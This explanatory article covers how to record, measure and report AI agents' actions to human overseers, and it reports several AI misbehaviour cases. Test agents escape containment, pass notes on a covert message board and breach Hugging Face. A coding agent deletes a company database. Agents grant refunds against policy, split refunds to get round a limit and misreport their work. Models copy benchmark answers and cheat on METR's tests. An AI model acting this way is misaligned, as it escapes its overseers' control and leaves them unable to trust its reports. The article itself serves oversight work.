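# Reporting on AI Agents to Human Overseers: What to Report, to Whom, and How to Keep Reports Honest

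## What does a report on an AI agent consist of?

An AI agent is a language model joined to software that lets it act, for example by searching a database, editing files, sending messages or moving money. It pursues a task over many steps, choosing each one based on the result of the last. Companies use agents in customer service, programming and office work, and AI laboratories also use them in research and safety tests. An agent's overseers are the people who bear some responsibility for its conduct and can do something about it. They may include the user who set the task, a manager, an engineer on call or a regulator. Hardly anyone watches an agent's steps as they happen, so overseers depend on reports such as dashboards, warnings, audits and the agent's own closing message.

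### Agents, tool calls and the records they leave

*From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (Zhu and Cai, 2026) divides an agent system into four parts: the model; the harness, which is the software that gives the model its instructions, tools, memory and permissions; the environment in which its actions take effect; and the person or institution that delegates the task. The model only produces text. Some of that text is a tool call, a request in a fixed format that names an operation and its details, such as a refund of 60 dollars on a given order. The harness passes the call to the payment system, which issues the refund and sends back a reply. The model receives the reply and chooses its next step.

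An online shop might use agents to handle 10,000 refund requests a week. A customer writes that a kettle arrived broken. An agent checks the customer's identity, looks up the order, reads the refund policy, issues the refund, tells the customer that the money is on its way and closes the ticket. *Beyond Task Completion* (Cao, Driouich and Thomas, 2026) sorts actions like these into reading, which retrieves information; writing, which changes something in the world; and communicating. Looking up the order is reading, issuing the refund is writing, and sending the message, which is all the customer sees, is communicating.

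The run leaves several records. The transcript is the full record of one run, including the agent's messages and reasoning, its tool calls and the replies. A log is a list of events that the surrounding software, such as the harness or the payment system, writes as they occur, so it does not depend on the agent's own account. A trace is the version of a run that a person sees on a screen, usually shortened or annotated. Engineers often use "trace" more loosely. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide to testing agents, uses it as another name for the transcript.

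The shop's head of customer service does not read transcripts, because one week's worth would take her 500 hours at three minutes each. Instead, she has a dashboard that lists 98% of requests as "completed correctly". The software counts a request as completed correctly if the agent has closed the ticket and the payment system has returned no error. 9,800 requests met this rule and 200 did not.

The shop is invented, but the setting is common. ITPro's *AI agents aren’t cutting it in customer service* covers a survey of more than 2,500 business leaders, in which nearly two-thirds already had customer-service agents running and 74% had shut down or rolled back at least one. The exact shares deserve some caution because a vendor, Sinch, commissioned the survey.

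### Why the final output is not enough

A flight-booking agent may end its run with the words "Your flight has been booked" even if the airline's database contains no reservation. Anthropic reserves the word "outcome" for the state of the database. The simplest reason to distrust a final message is that it is a claim, which someone has to check against something the agent did not write.

Checking the database settles whether the booking exists. It does not settle how the agent got there. Sharma, Barke and Zorn (2026), in *Willful Disobedience*, take apart a simulated airline case in which a customer with seven reservations suspects that she has booked some by mistake. The agent, running on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, found the clashing flights, cancelled two at her request and told her that both cancellations had succeeded and that refunds would follow within five to seven business days. The database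 ended in the correct state, so the benchmark gave the run full marks. AgentPex, the researchers' tool for comparing a transcript with the agent's instructions, gave it 85 out of 100. Most of the deductions were small: chatty phrasing, and messages that mixed a tool call with text for the customer. One matters more for reporting. The agent never looked the reservations up again after cancelling them. Its statement was true, but it had skipped the check that would have shown it to be true, and tool calls sometimes fail without any error message. (AgentPex had itself inferred that check from the task, so a stricter reader could say that the agent broke no written rule.)

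An agent can get a good result while breaking rules. Cao and colleagues ran GPT-5, Kimi-K2-Thinking and Mistral-Large-3 through simulated retail and airline service tasks, then re-examined the runs that the benchmark had scored as successes. Between 27% and 78% of those runs contained a violation, such as an action against company policy, a policy the agent had made up, or an ignored user instruction. The exact shares are uncertain because GPT-5 judged the runs, including its own, and the researchers' manual reading of 131 cases also found faults in the benchmark. Newer models would also give different numbers. But a benchmark that scores only the end state cannot detect rules broken along the way, whichever model it tests.

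The refund shop's agent could therefore issue a correct-looking payment and send a polite message without ever verifying who the customer was. Anthropic's sample test for a refund task accounts for this by checking the end state (ticket resolved, refund processed) and, separately, the tool calls, to see whether the agent verified identity, kept the refund to 100 dollars or less and sent a confirmation.

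### From the event to someone who can act

Every report on an agent depends on five steps: something happens, software records it, a person or program selects it from the rest of the record, a person or program describes it, and a person who can act on it reads the description. Information can be lost at each step, and later steps cannot restore it.

Some events an agent might report are over before a report could help. ICAEW's *AI agents behaving badly* (2026) describes how a coding agent took nine seconds to delete the database of PocketOS, a company that makes software for car rental firms. The founder was monitoring the agent at the time and could do nothing. When an action is that fast and hard to undo, only a limit on what the agent may do offers protection.

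Records can miss relevant facts because nobody arranged to record them. *We Can't Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here's What It Will Take* (Srikumar and Nguyen, 2026) describes a bank that uses agents to take on new clients. Logging every model call, reasoning step and tool call would be impractically expensive for the bank, and other companies hold much of the data and do not share it. At the refund shop, the harness might log that the agent issued a refund, while only the payment company has a record of which account received it. Omissions are even harder to detect. If an agent skips an identity check, the log has no entry for it, and a reader will notice only if they know there should be one.

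Selection is unavoidable, and it deliberately leaves things out. Srikumar and Nguyen recall that network security engineers came to log perhaps one data packet in every thousand because they could not keep them all. If the shop reviewed its refunds at that rate, someone would read ten transcripts a week, and any particular bad refund would have a one-in-a-thousand chance of being among them.

A description can be wrong, or it can be too coarse to show the problem. Suja Viswesan, an IBM vice-president, told CNBC about a customer-service agent that ignored the refund policy and approved refunds on its own, according to the Korean news site DigitalToday. If that agent worked at the shop, each improper refund would come with a closed ticket and no payment error, so the dashboard would include it in the 98%.

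A well-documented case of failure at the reading step is the July 2026 incident in which agents that OpenAI was testing on cybersecurity tasks escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. According to the technical report OpenAI later published, around 26 May an internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board, where agents left notes for one another inside a software-storage service. The team also saw agents reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert about suspicious network activity. Responders traced it to agents in a cybersecurity test and found that they were using the storage service both as a message board and to move through the network. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the test.

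On 5 July, after agents had overloaded the storage service, another alert led responders to discover that the service was compromised, and they took it offline. According to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents still did not know about the message board or understand what the communication between agents meant. Cybersecurity tests resumed on 7 July. Agents regained internet access on 8 July and compromised parts of Hugging Face's systems between 11 and 13 July.

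Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) treats these as signals that the company missed and failed to act on. OpenAI says more mildly that, with hindsight, some of them "could have triggered an earlier response". Either way, the event of 27 June had been recorded, selected and described, and a person had looked at it, so more logging would probably not have changed the decision.

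So "someone read it" is too weak a standard for the last step. According to *Keeping an Eye on AI*, a framework for human oversight by Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), the information must be available, the overseer must notice it and interpret it correctly, the overseer must have the authority, skill and willingness to intervene, and a workable intervention must exist. The staff on call in June noticed the activity but misjudged its importance. The founder of PocketOS presumably understood what he was seeing but had no way to stop it.

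### Five forms of report

Reports on agents come in five common forms, and much confusion comes from using one form when the overseer needs another. The last column shows what each might contain at the refund shop.

| Form | Question it answers | Who or what produces it | At the refund shop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Live dashboard | How are the agents doing at the moment, taken together? | Software, from logs | 98% completed correctly |
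| Alert | Does someone need to look at this now? | Software, when an event meets a preset condition | One account has received nine refunds in an hour |
| Periodic audit report | Over this period, did the agents keep to the rules, and did the controls on them work? | An auditor or compliance officer | Of 300 refunds from the last quarter, 12 lacked proof of purchase |
| Incident report | What went wrong in this case, why, and what will change? | Investigators, afterwards | How an agent came to pay one customer's refund to another |
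| Self-report | What does the agent claim to have done? | The agent | "I refunded 60 dollars to the customer's card" |

A dashboard condenses thousands of runs into a few numbers and suits an overseer who wants to see a trend. An alert concerns one event or pattern, and its usefulness depends on what happens next. CyberScoop reported that after the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI adopted a rule that staff receive an alert within 30 minutes of a detected problem and that work pauses automatically if the problem stays unresolved. In June, work could continue as long as nobody stopped it.

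Audit reports cover weeks or months and can reveal patterns that no single case would show. They fit what Gaube and colleagues call systemic oversight, in which developers redesign the system, and compliance oversight, in which compliance officers enforce obligations. In real-time oversight, by contrast, someone corrects an individual output. An incident report examines one failure in detail. OpenAI's is a fair example, with a dated chronology, an account of why the safeguards failed, and a plan for containment, monitoring, alignment (training models to behave as intended) and incident response. The company was reporting on itself, and it brought in two outside organisations, METR and Redwood Research, to assess the agents' behaviour and publish their own findings.

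An agent's self-report is the easiest kind of report to produce and the one that most users see. After the deletion at PocketOS, the founder asked the agent why it had done it. In the reply, which ICAEW quotes, the agent recited the rule against destructive commands and admitted to breaking it. The admission was frank but no use for prevention, and an agent's account of its reasons is weaker evidence than a log of its commands.

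Self-reports are also used in the other forms of report. The shop's dashboard uses two conditions to count a request as completed, and one is that the agent has closed the ticket. Closing a ticket is the agent's own declaration that the work is done, but the head of customer service may believe the dashboard is an independent measurement.

### When is a report honest?

An honest report is true and leaves out no material facts. A fact is material if an overseer who knew it might act differently.

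A report can easily pass one test and fail another. If an agent says it sent a confirmation email but its transcript contains no such call, the report fails on truth. Suppose instead that the agent sent 60 dollars to the wrong customer, then 60 dollars to the right one, and reported, "I refunded 60 dollars to the customer's card". Every word is true, but the report omits the first payment, so the shop doesn't know it is 60 dollars short. Cao and colleagues formalise part of this as "execution consistency", a match between the actions an agent claims and the actions it took. They define the match in both directions, so it can catch actions the agent left out as well as actions it falsely claimed.

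Neither test depends on the agent's motive, because a false report misinforms the overseer whether or not anyone meant to deceive. Agents do sometimes misreport their work, but an agent can also produce a false report without any deception, for example by passing on an out-of-date reply from a payment system.

A report can be complete without including every record. If the shop's engineers sent the head of customer service all 10,000 transcripts, she would learn almost nothing, since people overlook errors even in much shorter records. What counts as material also depends on the reader. The customer needs to know when the money will arrive, the head of customer service needs to know whether agents are breaking the refund policy, and an auditor needs to know whether anyone would have noticed if they were.

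The figure of 98% can fail either test. Suppose 150 of the 9,800 refunds went to people who were not entitled to them. The count is accurate, but the word "correctly" is false, because the counting rule did not include entitlement. The shop could make the label true by changing it to "closed without payment error". But if one of the remaining 200 requests was a 60-dollar refund that an agent had entered as 60,000, the dashboard would still omit what the head of customer service most needed to know that week.

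## What should be recorded, and which measures should be shown?

The refund shop's dashboard counted a request as "completed correctly" when the ticket was closed and the payment went through without an error, because those were the facts its software recorded. Nobody can count improper refunds from a log that does not record who was entitled to one. The choice of what to record therefore comes before the choice of what to display. It is also harder to correct later than a badly designed chart, because the shop cannot go back and log last month's approvals.

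### What an event record should contain

An event record describes one action that an agent took or attempted. TechTarget's *What CISOs need to know about AI audit logs*, a checklist for heads of information security, includes the user or agent behind each action, the model version and its safety settings, the time, the input and output, the data and tools involved, errors, human interventions, and whether the action succeeded. These cover most of what an overseer needs, but the checklist has less on the agent's permissions. Without those, a reader cannot tell whether the agent was allowed to issue a refund, for example.

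Here is one full record from the refund shop. A customer has returned a coffee machine and wants 140 dollars back. The shop's agents may refund up to 100 dollars on their own, and the harness holds anything larger until a supervisor decides.

| Field | Question it answers | Entry |
|---|---|---|
| Time | When did each thing happen? | 14 September 2026: call 10:42:07, approval 10:45:31, payment 10:45:33 |
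| Run and step | Where is this in the transcript? | Run 48213, step 6 |
| Agent and version | Which agent acted, under which instructions? | Refund agent, version 3.2 |
| Model | Which model did the harness request, and which one answered? | Requested: model A. Answered: model A, June release |
| Source of the task | Which person or agent asked for the work? | Customer 20771, through the returns form |
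| Authority | What could the agent do without asking? | Refund up to 100 dollars per order (refund policy 12) |
| Tool call and arguments | What exactly did the agent try to do? | Issue refund: order 55310, 140 dollars, original card |
| Denial | Did anything block the call, and why? | Harness held the call: sum above limit |
| Approval | Who allowed it? | Supervisor 14 |
| Human intervention | Did a person change anything? | Supervisor 14 lowered the sum to 120 dollars because the customer kept the milk jug |
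| Result | What did the other system reply? | Payment company accepted 120 dollars |

Without the last five rows, an investigator would know only that an agent with a 100-dollar limit had handled a request.

When agents act through their own accounts, records need to be clear about who requested the task. GitLab, whose platform companies use to store and build software, offers agents that write and change code. GitLab's *Audit AI events* explains that by default the log names a service account as the author of an agent's actions and records the person who started the session in separate fields. An auditor who searched only the author field would not find that person. If one agent hands work to another, the record should name both agents and the person whose request began the chain.

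Logs can easily leave out approvals and denials. By default, GitLab lets agents read freely but has them ask a person before they write or delete anything, so the person's answer may be the most important decision in the session. Yet GitLab's *Stream AI audit events to external destinations (Beta)*, a plan for sending the log to a company's security systems, lists eleven event types, none of them for an approval or a denial. They cover the start and end of a session, messages to and from the user and the model, and tool calls that ran, failed or ran again. From these events alone, an auditor could see that a deletion took place but would have to infer that somebody approved it.

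### The OpenTelemetry conventions

If one company's software logs a "tool" and another's logs a "function", the terms must be matched before anyone can count tool calls across both. OpenTelemetry, an open-source project that develops common formats for logs and measurements, is working on a shared vocabulary for generative AI. Its basic unit is the span, a timed record of one operation. OpenTelemetry's *Inside the LLM Call* describes a run as producing one span for the whole agent and, under it, one for each model request and each tool call. A refund run with seven model requests and six tool calls would produce 14 spans.

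OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* has fields for the conversation and for the agent's name, identifier and version. It has separate fields for the model the software requested and the model that answered. These can differ, for example when a provider answers a request for "gpt-4" with a particular dated release. Several coding agents, including VS Code Copilot, OpenAI's Codex and Claude Code, export data in OpenTelemetry's format, though not all export the same kinds of data.

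The main weakness for an overseer is that the default settings leave out a tool call's arguments and result. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* requires only one field in every tool-call record, the type of operation, and adds the type of error if the call failed. It recommends the tool's name and the call's identifier. The arguments and result are optional, and the software records them only if someone switches them on. Under those defaults, the record of the coffee machine refund would look the same as the record of a 60,000-dollar refund. Both would show that an agent called the refund tool, how long the call took and that no error came back.

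Even with the optional fields switched on, OpenTelemetry's *Gen AI* lists no fields for authority, denial, approval or human intervention. A company can add its own, but its records then lose some of the comparability that a shared vocabulary was meant to provide. *Gen AI* does list fields for an evaluation's name, score and explanation, so the shop could store the result of an outcome check beside the run it concerns.

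The vocabulary is also unfinished. In *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions*, a post on the site of the software vendor TrueFoundry, Wang (2026) reports that the project moved the conventions to a separate repository in June 2026, still labels them as in development, and had made no official release there by 21 August. According to Greptime (2026), another vendor, version 1.37 replaced the field "gen_ai.system" with "gen_ai.provider.name". A dashboard that searches only for the old name misses every record that uses the new one, so its counts fall even though the agents are as busy as before. Storing the version of the conventions with each record makes such a drop easier to explain.

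More detail does not always make a log more useful. OpenTelemetry used to treat each message in a conversation as a separate event, and Greptime says that long conversations produced so many events that people struggled to search them and link them together. OpenTelemetry now keeps the messages from each model request together.

### Cost, privacy and retention

OpenTelemetry has reasons for leaving content out by default. Prompts and replies are often large and sensitive, which raises storage costs and may bring privacy law into play, and the engineers who need to see that a call failed may have no business reading a customer's messages. The conventions offer three arrangements:

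- Record no content, which is the default.
- Record content in the spans, which suits testing before launch or small volumes of data.
- Store content in a separate place and put a reference to it in the span, which OpenTelemetry recommends for live systems with large volumes or sensitive data.

The last of these would suit the refund shop. An engineer could see that step 6 had failed, but only someone investigating a complaint could open the conversation.

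Cost limits logging more in some businesses than in others. Srikumar and Nguyen's bank could not afford to keep and process every step. If the refund shop's transcripts average 200 kilobytes each, a week's worth comes to two gigabytes, which is cheap to store. Privacy and the staff time needed to use the transcripts are probably tighter limits there.

Srikumar and Nguyen complain that companies currently choose what to monitor based on engineering budgets rather than risk. They would put much more effort into monitoring an agent that runs compliance checks on loan applications than into monitoring one that summarises meeting notes. The shop could apply the same principle within a single agent by keeping the arguments and results of every refund call but only the time and status of most order look-ups. A sum and an order number take up little space and reveal less than a conversation. OpenTelemetry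 also lets companies alter content before they store it, so the shop can remove card numbers and keep the sums.

Default settings can leave a company with less of a record than it thinks it has. GitLab doesn't store agent events until someone turns storage on. For some kinds of session, it keeps only details such as status, timing, model and tool names. Companies that run their own gateway between the agents and the models must also configure the gateway to forward events, or the dashboard receives none. An overseer who sees an empty dashboard could easily conclude that no agents had run.

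Retention also involves a trade-off. If the shop deletes conversations after 30 days, a leak exposes fewer customers, but an investigator cannot check what the agent told a customer who complains on day 40. The shop could reasonably keep refund records for as long as customers can dispute a payment and delete the conversations sooner, unless the law requires it to keep them. Srikumar and Nguyen want a shared format to include rules from the start on what to log, who may read it and how long to keep it. If the rules were added later, companies would already have years of data collected without them.

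### Activity, outcome, conduct and oversight

Measures of activity show how much agents did. GitLab's AI Governance Dashboard, in beta in 2026, opens with three such measures, the totals of agents, sessions and tool calls for the last week or 30 days. Each total comes with its daily trend and a comparison with the preceding period. A sudden rise in these totals may reveal that a team has adopted a new agent, and other parts of the dashboard help an overseer check whether the company approved the agents in use.

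If tool calls rise from 60,000 to 90,000, the agents may have done more work, become stuck in loops or searched for a way around a block. An overseer cannot tell which from counts of agents, sessions and calls. Dividing tool calls by sessions helps a little, because it separates a rise in demand from a rise in effort per task. The counts also don't show whether the code was right, whether the agents had permission or whether anyone reviewed the work. Answers to some of these questions would have to come from individual sessions, which GitLab lets an overseer open on its own platform to see the prompt, tools, model and project.

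Outcome measures show how often the work turned out right. The basic one is the number of completions confirmed by an outcome check, divided by the number of tasks attempted. A vendor's "completion rate" may measure something else. GitLab's *Agent platform sessions* defines it as the proportion of sessions that finished, which includes sessions the agent ends with "I could not find the bug." The refund shop's outcome check would look in the payment company's records for the right sum in the right account and compare the order with the refund policy. The denominator should be all requests, since dividing by closed tickets would let the rate rise whenever agents left hard cases open. Unchecked cases should be counted separately, not as successes.

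Measures of conduct show whether agents stayed within their permissions. One is the share of actions requiring authority that an agent took without having it. Another is the share of denials after which the agent tried again. Suppose the harness blocks a 140-dollar refund and the agent then issues two 70-dollar refunds on the same order. If similar attempts follow 15 of the week's 120 denials, the rate is 12.5%. Dividing those 15 cases by all 10,000 runs would give 0.15%, which an overseer would probably ignore. The log must also record denials separately from errors, because trying again is normal after a network failure but may not be after a denial.

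Measures of oversight cover the people and procedures around the agents. They include the share of runs that a person reviewed and the detection delay, which is the time it takes for someone who can act on an event to learn of it. Detection delay can also be expressed as the share of discovered errors that were found within a day, though this leaves out errors that nobody ever finds. The recording software can limit how soon an overseer learns of an event. GitLab collects sessions from the coding agents Cursor and Codex every 30 minutes, so an overseer who relies on its dashboard may learn of an action half an hour late.

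The choice of denominator matters here too. ServiceNow's *AI Agent Analytics dashboard* includes a chart that divides tools into autonomous and supervised. If nine of ten tools are supervised but the tenth accounts for most of the calls, the chart will make supervision look far more common than it is.

### When every group improves and the total falls

Suppose the refund shop adopts its outcome check and sorts the results by whether the customer lives in the shop's country or abroad. Foreign cases are harder because they involve other currencies and consumer rules. In week 2, a promotional sale abroad doubles the number of foreign cases.

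| | Week 1 correct | Week 2 correct |
|---|---|---|
| Domestic | 9,405 of 9,500 (99.0%) | 8,928 of 9,000 (99.2%) |
| Foreign | 395 of 500 (79.0%) | 810 of 1,000 (81.0%) |
| All | 9,800 of 10,000 (98.0%) | 9,738 of 10,000 (97.4%) |

Agents did better with domestic customers and better with foreign ones, and the overall rate fell. Statisticians call this kind of reversal Simpson's paradox. The overall rate is an average of the two group rates, weighted by each group's share of the cases:

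- Week 1: 0.95 × 99.0% + 0.05 × 79.0% = 98.0%
- Week 2: 0.90 × 99.2% + 0.10 × 81.0% = 97.4%

Applying week 2's rates to week 1's mix of cases separates the two effects: 0.95 × 99.2% + 0.05 × 81.0% = 98.3%. Better work alone would have raised the total by 0.3 points, but the larger share of hard cases lowered it by 0.9 points.

A standard significance test would not help the head of customer service much. The gains within each group are small enough to be due to chance, but the fall in the total is too large to be due to chance alone. The test would therefore flag only the fall, which the agents' performance did not cause. If she responded by restoring last month's version of the agent, she might make things worse.

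The total is still worth knowing because it shows how many customers got a wrong result (262 in week 2, up from 200), while the group rates show how well the agents work. The split also shows that foreign customers' cases were about 24 times as likely to go wrong as domestic customers' cases. Gaube and colleagues give fairness between groups as an example of something overseers monitor across many decisions, since a single case cannot reveal it. A shop could also split its figures by product, language and payment method, but rates for groups of a dozen cases vary widely from week to week. It makes sense to split the figures where someone would act differently depending on the result.

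### How an average hides one severe error

Suppose that one of the 262 wrong cases in week 2 was a $60 refund that an agent entered as $60,000, and that a supervisor approved it in a batch with dozens of others. If that case had gone well, the success rate would have been 97.39% instead of 97.38%, and the dashboard shows both as 97.4%.

An average in dollars is only slightly better. If the shop issued 9,400 refunds that week and the others averaged 60 dollars, the mistake would raise the average to about 66, which an overseer could attribute to customers returning more expensive goods. The median refund would not change. The conduct measures would not show the mistake either, because the supervisor's approval brought the refund within the agent's authority.

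If each of the other 261 wrong cases cost 60 dollars, they cost 15,660 dollars together. The single mistake cost 59,940 dollars, nearly four times as much. The simplest remedy is to show the largest single loss beside the rate. Some harms have no obvious price, such as an agent sending one customer's address to another. For those, the shop could define a few severity classes and list every case in the worst class.

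### A specimen dashboard

Gaube and colleagues describe monitoring as checking a system against benchmarks, such as preset thresholds, and intervention as what an overseer does when monitoring reveals a risk. A measure that would not change anyone's decision can stay in the log. The example below shows week 2 at the refund shop, with a decision beside each measure. The thresholds are illustrative, and the shop would set its own based on what an error costs and how much its staff can handle.

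| Kind | Measure | Week 2 | Decision it informs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activity | Foreign cases ÷ all cases | 1,000 of 10,000 (10%) | Above 8%: assign more staff to foreign cases |
| Activity | Tool calls ÷ cases | 71,000 for 10,000 (7.1 each) | Above 9: an engineer looks for agents stuck in loops |
| Outcome | Domestic cases confirmed correct ÷ domestic cases | 8,928 of 9,000 (99.2%) | Below 98.5%: consider restoring the previous version of the agent |
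| Outcome | Foreign cases confirmed correct ÷ foreign cases | 810 of 1,000 (81.0%) | Below 90%: staff approve every foreign refund until engineers find the cause |
| Outcome | Largest single loss ÷ all losses | 59,940 of 75,600 dollars (79%) | Any loss above 1,000 dollars: recover the money and open an incident report |
| Conduct | Refunds outside authority ÷ refunds issued | 9 of 9,400 (0.1%) | Any: close the route that the agent used |
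| Conduct | Denials followed by another attempt ÷ denials | 15 of 120 (12.5%) | Above 5%: read the transcripts and tighten the agent's permissions |
| Oversight | Runs reviewed by a person ÷ all runs | 100 of 10,000 (1%) | Below 1%: give reviewers more time or slow the agents down |
| Oversight | Wrong cases found within a day ÷ wrong cases found | 223 of 262 (85%) | Below 95%: run the outcome check more often |
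| Oversight | Refunds with a full event record ÷ refunds in the payment company's records | 9,353 of 9,400 (99.5%) | Below 100%: find the software that is not logging |

The overall success rate is left out because the head of customer service could not tell what to do from a fall to 97.4%. From the two group rates, she can see that she can leave the domestic agents alone and put staff on the foreign refunds. The last measure compares the shop's log with another company's record, so it can reveal 47 refunds that are absent from the log or only partly recorded there. A count based on the shop's log alone could not detect a refund that had no entry.

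## When are summary statistics enough, and when must the logs be read?

The head of customer service knows from the week 2 dashboard that 190 foreign refunds went wrong, but not why. The agents may be converting currencies badly or misreading one country's consumer rules. She could read 20 transcripts of these failed refunds in an hour and would probably find the cause.

A statistic is quick to read and easy to compare from week to week, but someone has to decide in advance what it counts. Transcripts can help with questions nobody had thought of when the agent ran, but they are slow to read, and the shop produces 500 hours of reading every week. Some new questions can be answered with a search because the log records the relevant fact in a fixed field. Finding refunds above 1,000 dollars, for example, takes seconds. But no field shows whether an agent gave in to a customer's pleading, so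 someone has to read the conversation to find out.

### What the logs revealed about test scores

The clearest evidence on what scores leave out comes from benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test tasks with automatic scoring. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, argue that a score can misstate what an agent can do, fail to predict how useful it will be in real work, or fail to show dangerous actions it took on the way to a correct result.

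They tested the argument on τ-Bench Airline, a set of 50 simulated customer-service tasks, with runs from 13 models that included GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. They examined pass^5, an estimate of how often an agent would succeed at the same task five times in a row. If an agent makes n attempts at a task and gets c right, the estimate for that task is C(c,5) ÷ C(n,5), where C(n,5) is the number of ways to choose five attempts out of n. An agent that gets nine out of ten attempts right scores 126 ÷ 252, or 50%. The benchmark score is the average over all tasks.

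The researchers looked first for tasks that nearly every agent failed and tasks on which the stronger models did relatively badly, since a broken task can produce either pattern. They had AI readers examine the failed runs and then checked every task by hand. Half of the 50 tasks were faulty. In nine, the answer key contradicted the airline policy the agent had to follow, so an agent could lose marks for obeying the rules. Eight had ambiguous instructions, and eight had errors in the database or the grading. Without the faulty tasks, the average pass^5 rose from 20.8% to 40.0%.

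Those two averages imply that agents scored only 1.6% on the faulty tasks. Some of the rise may come from the method, since the search started from failures and so would have missed faulty tasks that agents passed by luck. But researchers at Amazon, in a separate review, reached the same verdict on 41 of the 50 tasks, so most of the faults are probably real.

The same logs also showed a weakness in some agents. In 13 of the sound tasks, the simulated customer presses for something the policy forbids. Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4 Turbo had roughly equal pass^5 scores, but GPT-4 Turbo was about four times as likely to give in and grant an improper credit, refund or upgrade. Both models are old now, but a shop choosing between two current ones could face the same problem, and for a refund desk, how often the agent gives in might matter more than its score.

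Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025), in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, found a similar mixture on a larger scale. They ran agents 21,730 times across nine models and nine benchmarks, for about $40,000, and used an AI reader to inspect the logs from four of the benchmarks. Some agents had looked up the benchmark on Hugging Face and copied the answers, which inflated their scores. Others had booked flights with the wrong credit card. On one benchmark, where agents were instructed not to guess, Claude Opus 4.1 sometimes withheld an answer after finding the right information, which lowered its score. The researchers also discovered that test data had leaked into one of their agent set-ups for the airline benchmark, and they excluded results they had already paid for.

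Reading the logs raised some scores, lowered others, and showed that some were worthless, so an overseer can't correct the scores by subtracting a fixed amount, such as ten points, from each.

Kirgis and colleagues argue that building better benchmarks isn't enough, because designers can't foresee every shortcut an agent will find. They also argue that outcomes aren't all that matters. A benchmark is supposed to predict behaviour elsewhere, so it matters whether a success would survive a small change in conditions. This second argument is convincing for tests, but less so for a business that checks the outcome of every real task. The refund shop has little reason to care how an agent found an order number, though it still has to care whether the agent verified the customer's identity.

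The objection about cost is stronger. Kirgis and colleagues argue that reading a few logs closely yields more information than paying for extra runs. AI readers can reduce the cost further, but in the Kirgis study they marked 33 and 35 tasks as faulty, while the manual check confirmed 25.

### One measurement with three values

A dispute about how to label a few transcripts can completely change a headline figure. In June 2026, METR (2026) tried to measure the "50% time horizon" of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. This is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person would need, that a model completes half the time. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, the test had more than 100 coding tasks that take people from a few minutes to a whole day.

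GPT-5.6 Sol often cheated, which METR defines as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using a strategy the task forbids. In one task, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed the hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. A scorer that looked only at the final submission could have counted these runs as successes, so METR had to decide how to treat them.

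| Treatment of cheating runs | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | None published |

The highest value is at least 24 times the lowest, although the model's behaviour is the same in every row. METR considers none of the three robust. Counting the runs as failures understates the model's ability if it could have solved some of those tasks honestly, while counting them as successes credits it with a skill the test was not meant to measure.

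Discarding the runs left METR with no data for several of the most informative long tasks. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos et al., 2026) notes that METR has found more cheating on its hardest agent tasks, so the discarded runs are probably not a random selection. The remaining data hardly constrain the estimate, since its upper limit of 11,400 hours is more than five years of full-time work.

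METR instead relied on benchmark results that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend to judge that the model was not significantly beyond the state of the art. It also reported that GPT-5.6 Sol had a higher detected rate of cheating than any public model it had tested with the same harness. It did not publish that rate or the share of successful runs that involved cheating. If it had published both for each task, a reader could see how many disputed runs account for the difference between 11 hours and 270 hours.

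Disputed labels don't always matter this much. Suppose the refund shop can't decide whether the 15 cases in which an agent tried again after a denial count as correct. They make up 0.15% of the week's cases, so the success rate barely changes either way. The shop can calculate the rate under each plausible way of counting them. If every result leads to the same decision, the summary statistic is enough. If not, someone has to read the disputed cases, and the report should show the range of results.

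### How many logs are enough?

Suppose one run in 1,000 goes badly wrong. The chance that n randomly chosen logs include no bad runs is 0.999^n, so the chance that they include at least one is 1 − 0.999^n.

| Logs read | Reading time at three minutes each | Chance of including a bad run |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5 hours | 10% |
| 300 | 15 hours | 26% |
| 1,000 | 50 hours | 63% |
| 3,000 | 150 hours | 95% |

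At that rate, the refund shop has about ten bad runs a week. Its staff review 100 runs a week, so in about nine weeks out of ten they will see no bad runs. They would need 30 weeks to read 3,000 logs, and by then engineers would probably have changed the agent several times. The table's figures also apply only if readers recognise every bad run they see. If they notice only half, the shop needs about 6,000 logs for the same 95% chance of catching at least one.

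It is easy to overrate a sample of logs that contains no bad runs. The highest rate of bad runs, p, that is still reasonably compatible with finding none in n logs is given by (1 − p)^n = 0.05. The solution is close to 3 ÷ n, which statisticians call the rule of three. After 300 clean logs, the true rate could still be about 1%, which for the shop would mean 100 bad refunds a week.

Small samples work well for finding common problems. If one cause lies behind a fifth of the failed foreign refunds, a random sample of 20 failures has a 99% chance of including at least one case of it. An hour spent reading logs is therefore a good use of the head of customer service's time, though she would learn almost nothing in that hour about a fault that affects one run in 1,000.

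### Which logs should people read?

A random sample gives every run the same chance of selection. It's the simplest way to estimate a rate, but reviewers spend most of their reading time on uneventful runs.

With risk-weighted sampling, reviewers read more logs from the groups where they expect trouble or where an error would do more harm. Suppose eight of the shop's ten bad runs are among its 1,000 foreign cases and two are among its 9,000 domestic ones. If the reviewers read 80 foreign logs and 20 domestic ones, their chance of catching at least one bad run rises from about 10% with a random sample to 49%. If they guess wrong about where the risk is, they do worse than with a random sample.

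Reviewers also have to undo the weighting before they report a rate. Suppose they find ordinary errors in 16 of the 80 foreign cases and in none of the 20 domestic ones. Each foreign log represents 12.5 cases, so the estimated error rate is 200 in 10,000, or 2%, not the 16% seen in the sample. Weighting helps reviewers find bad runs, but it can make the overall rate less certain. Here each domestic log represents 450 cases, so a single domestic error would have raised the estimate to 6.5%.

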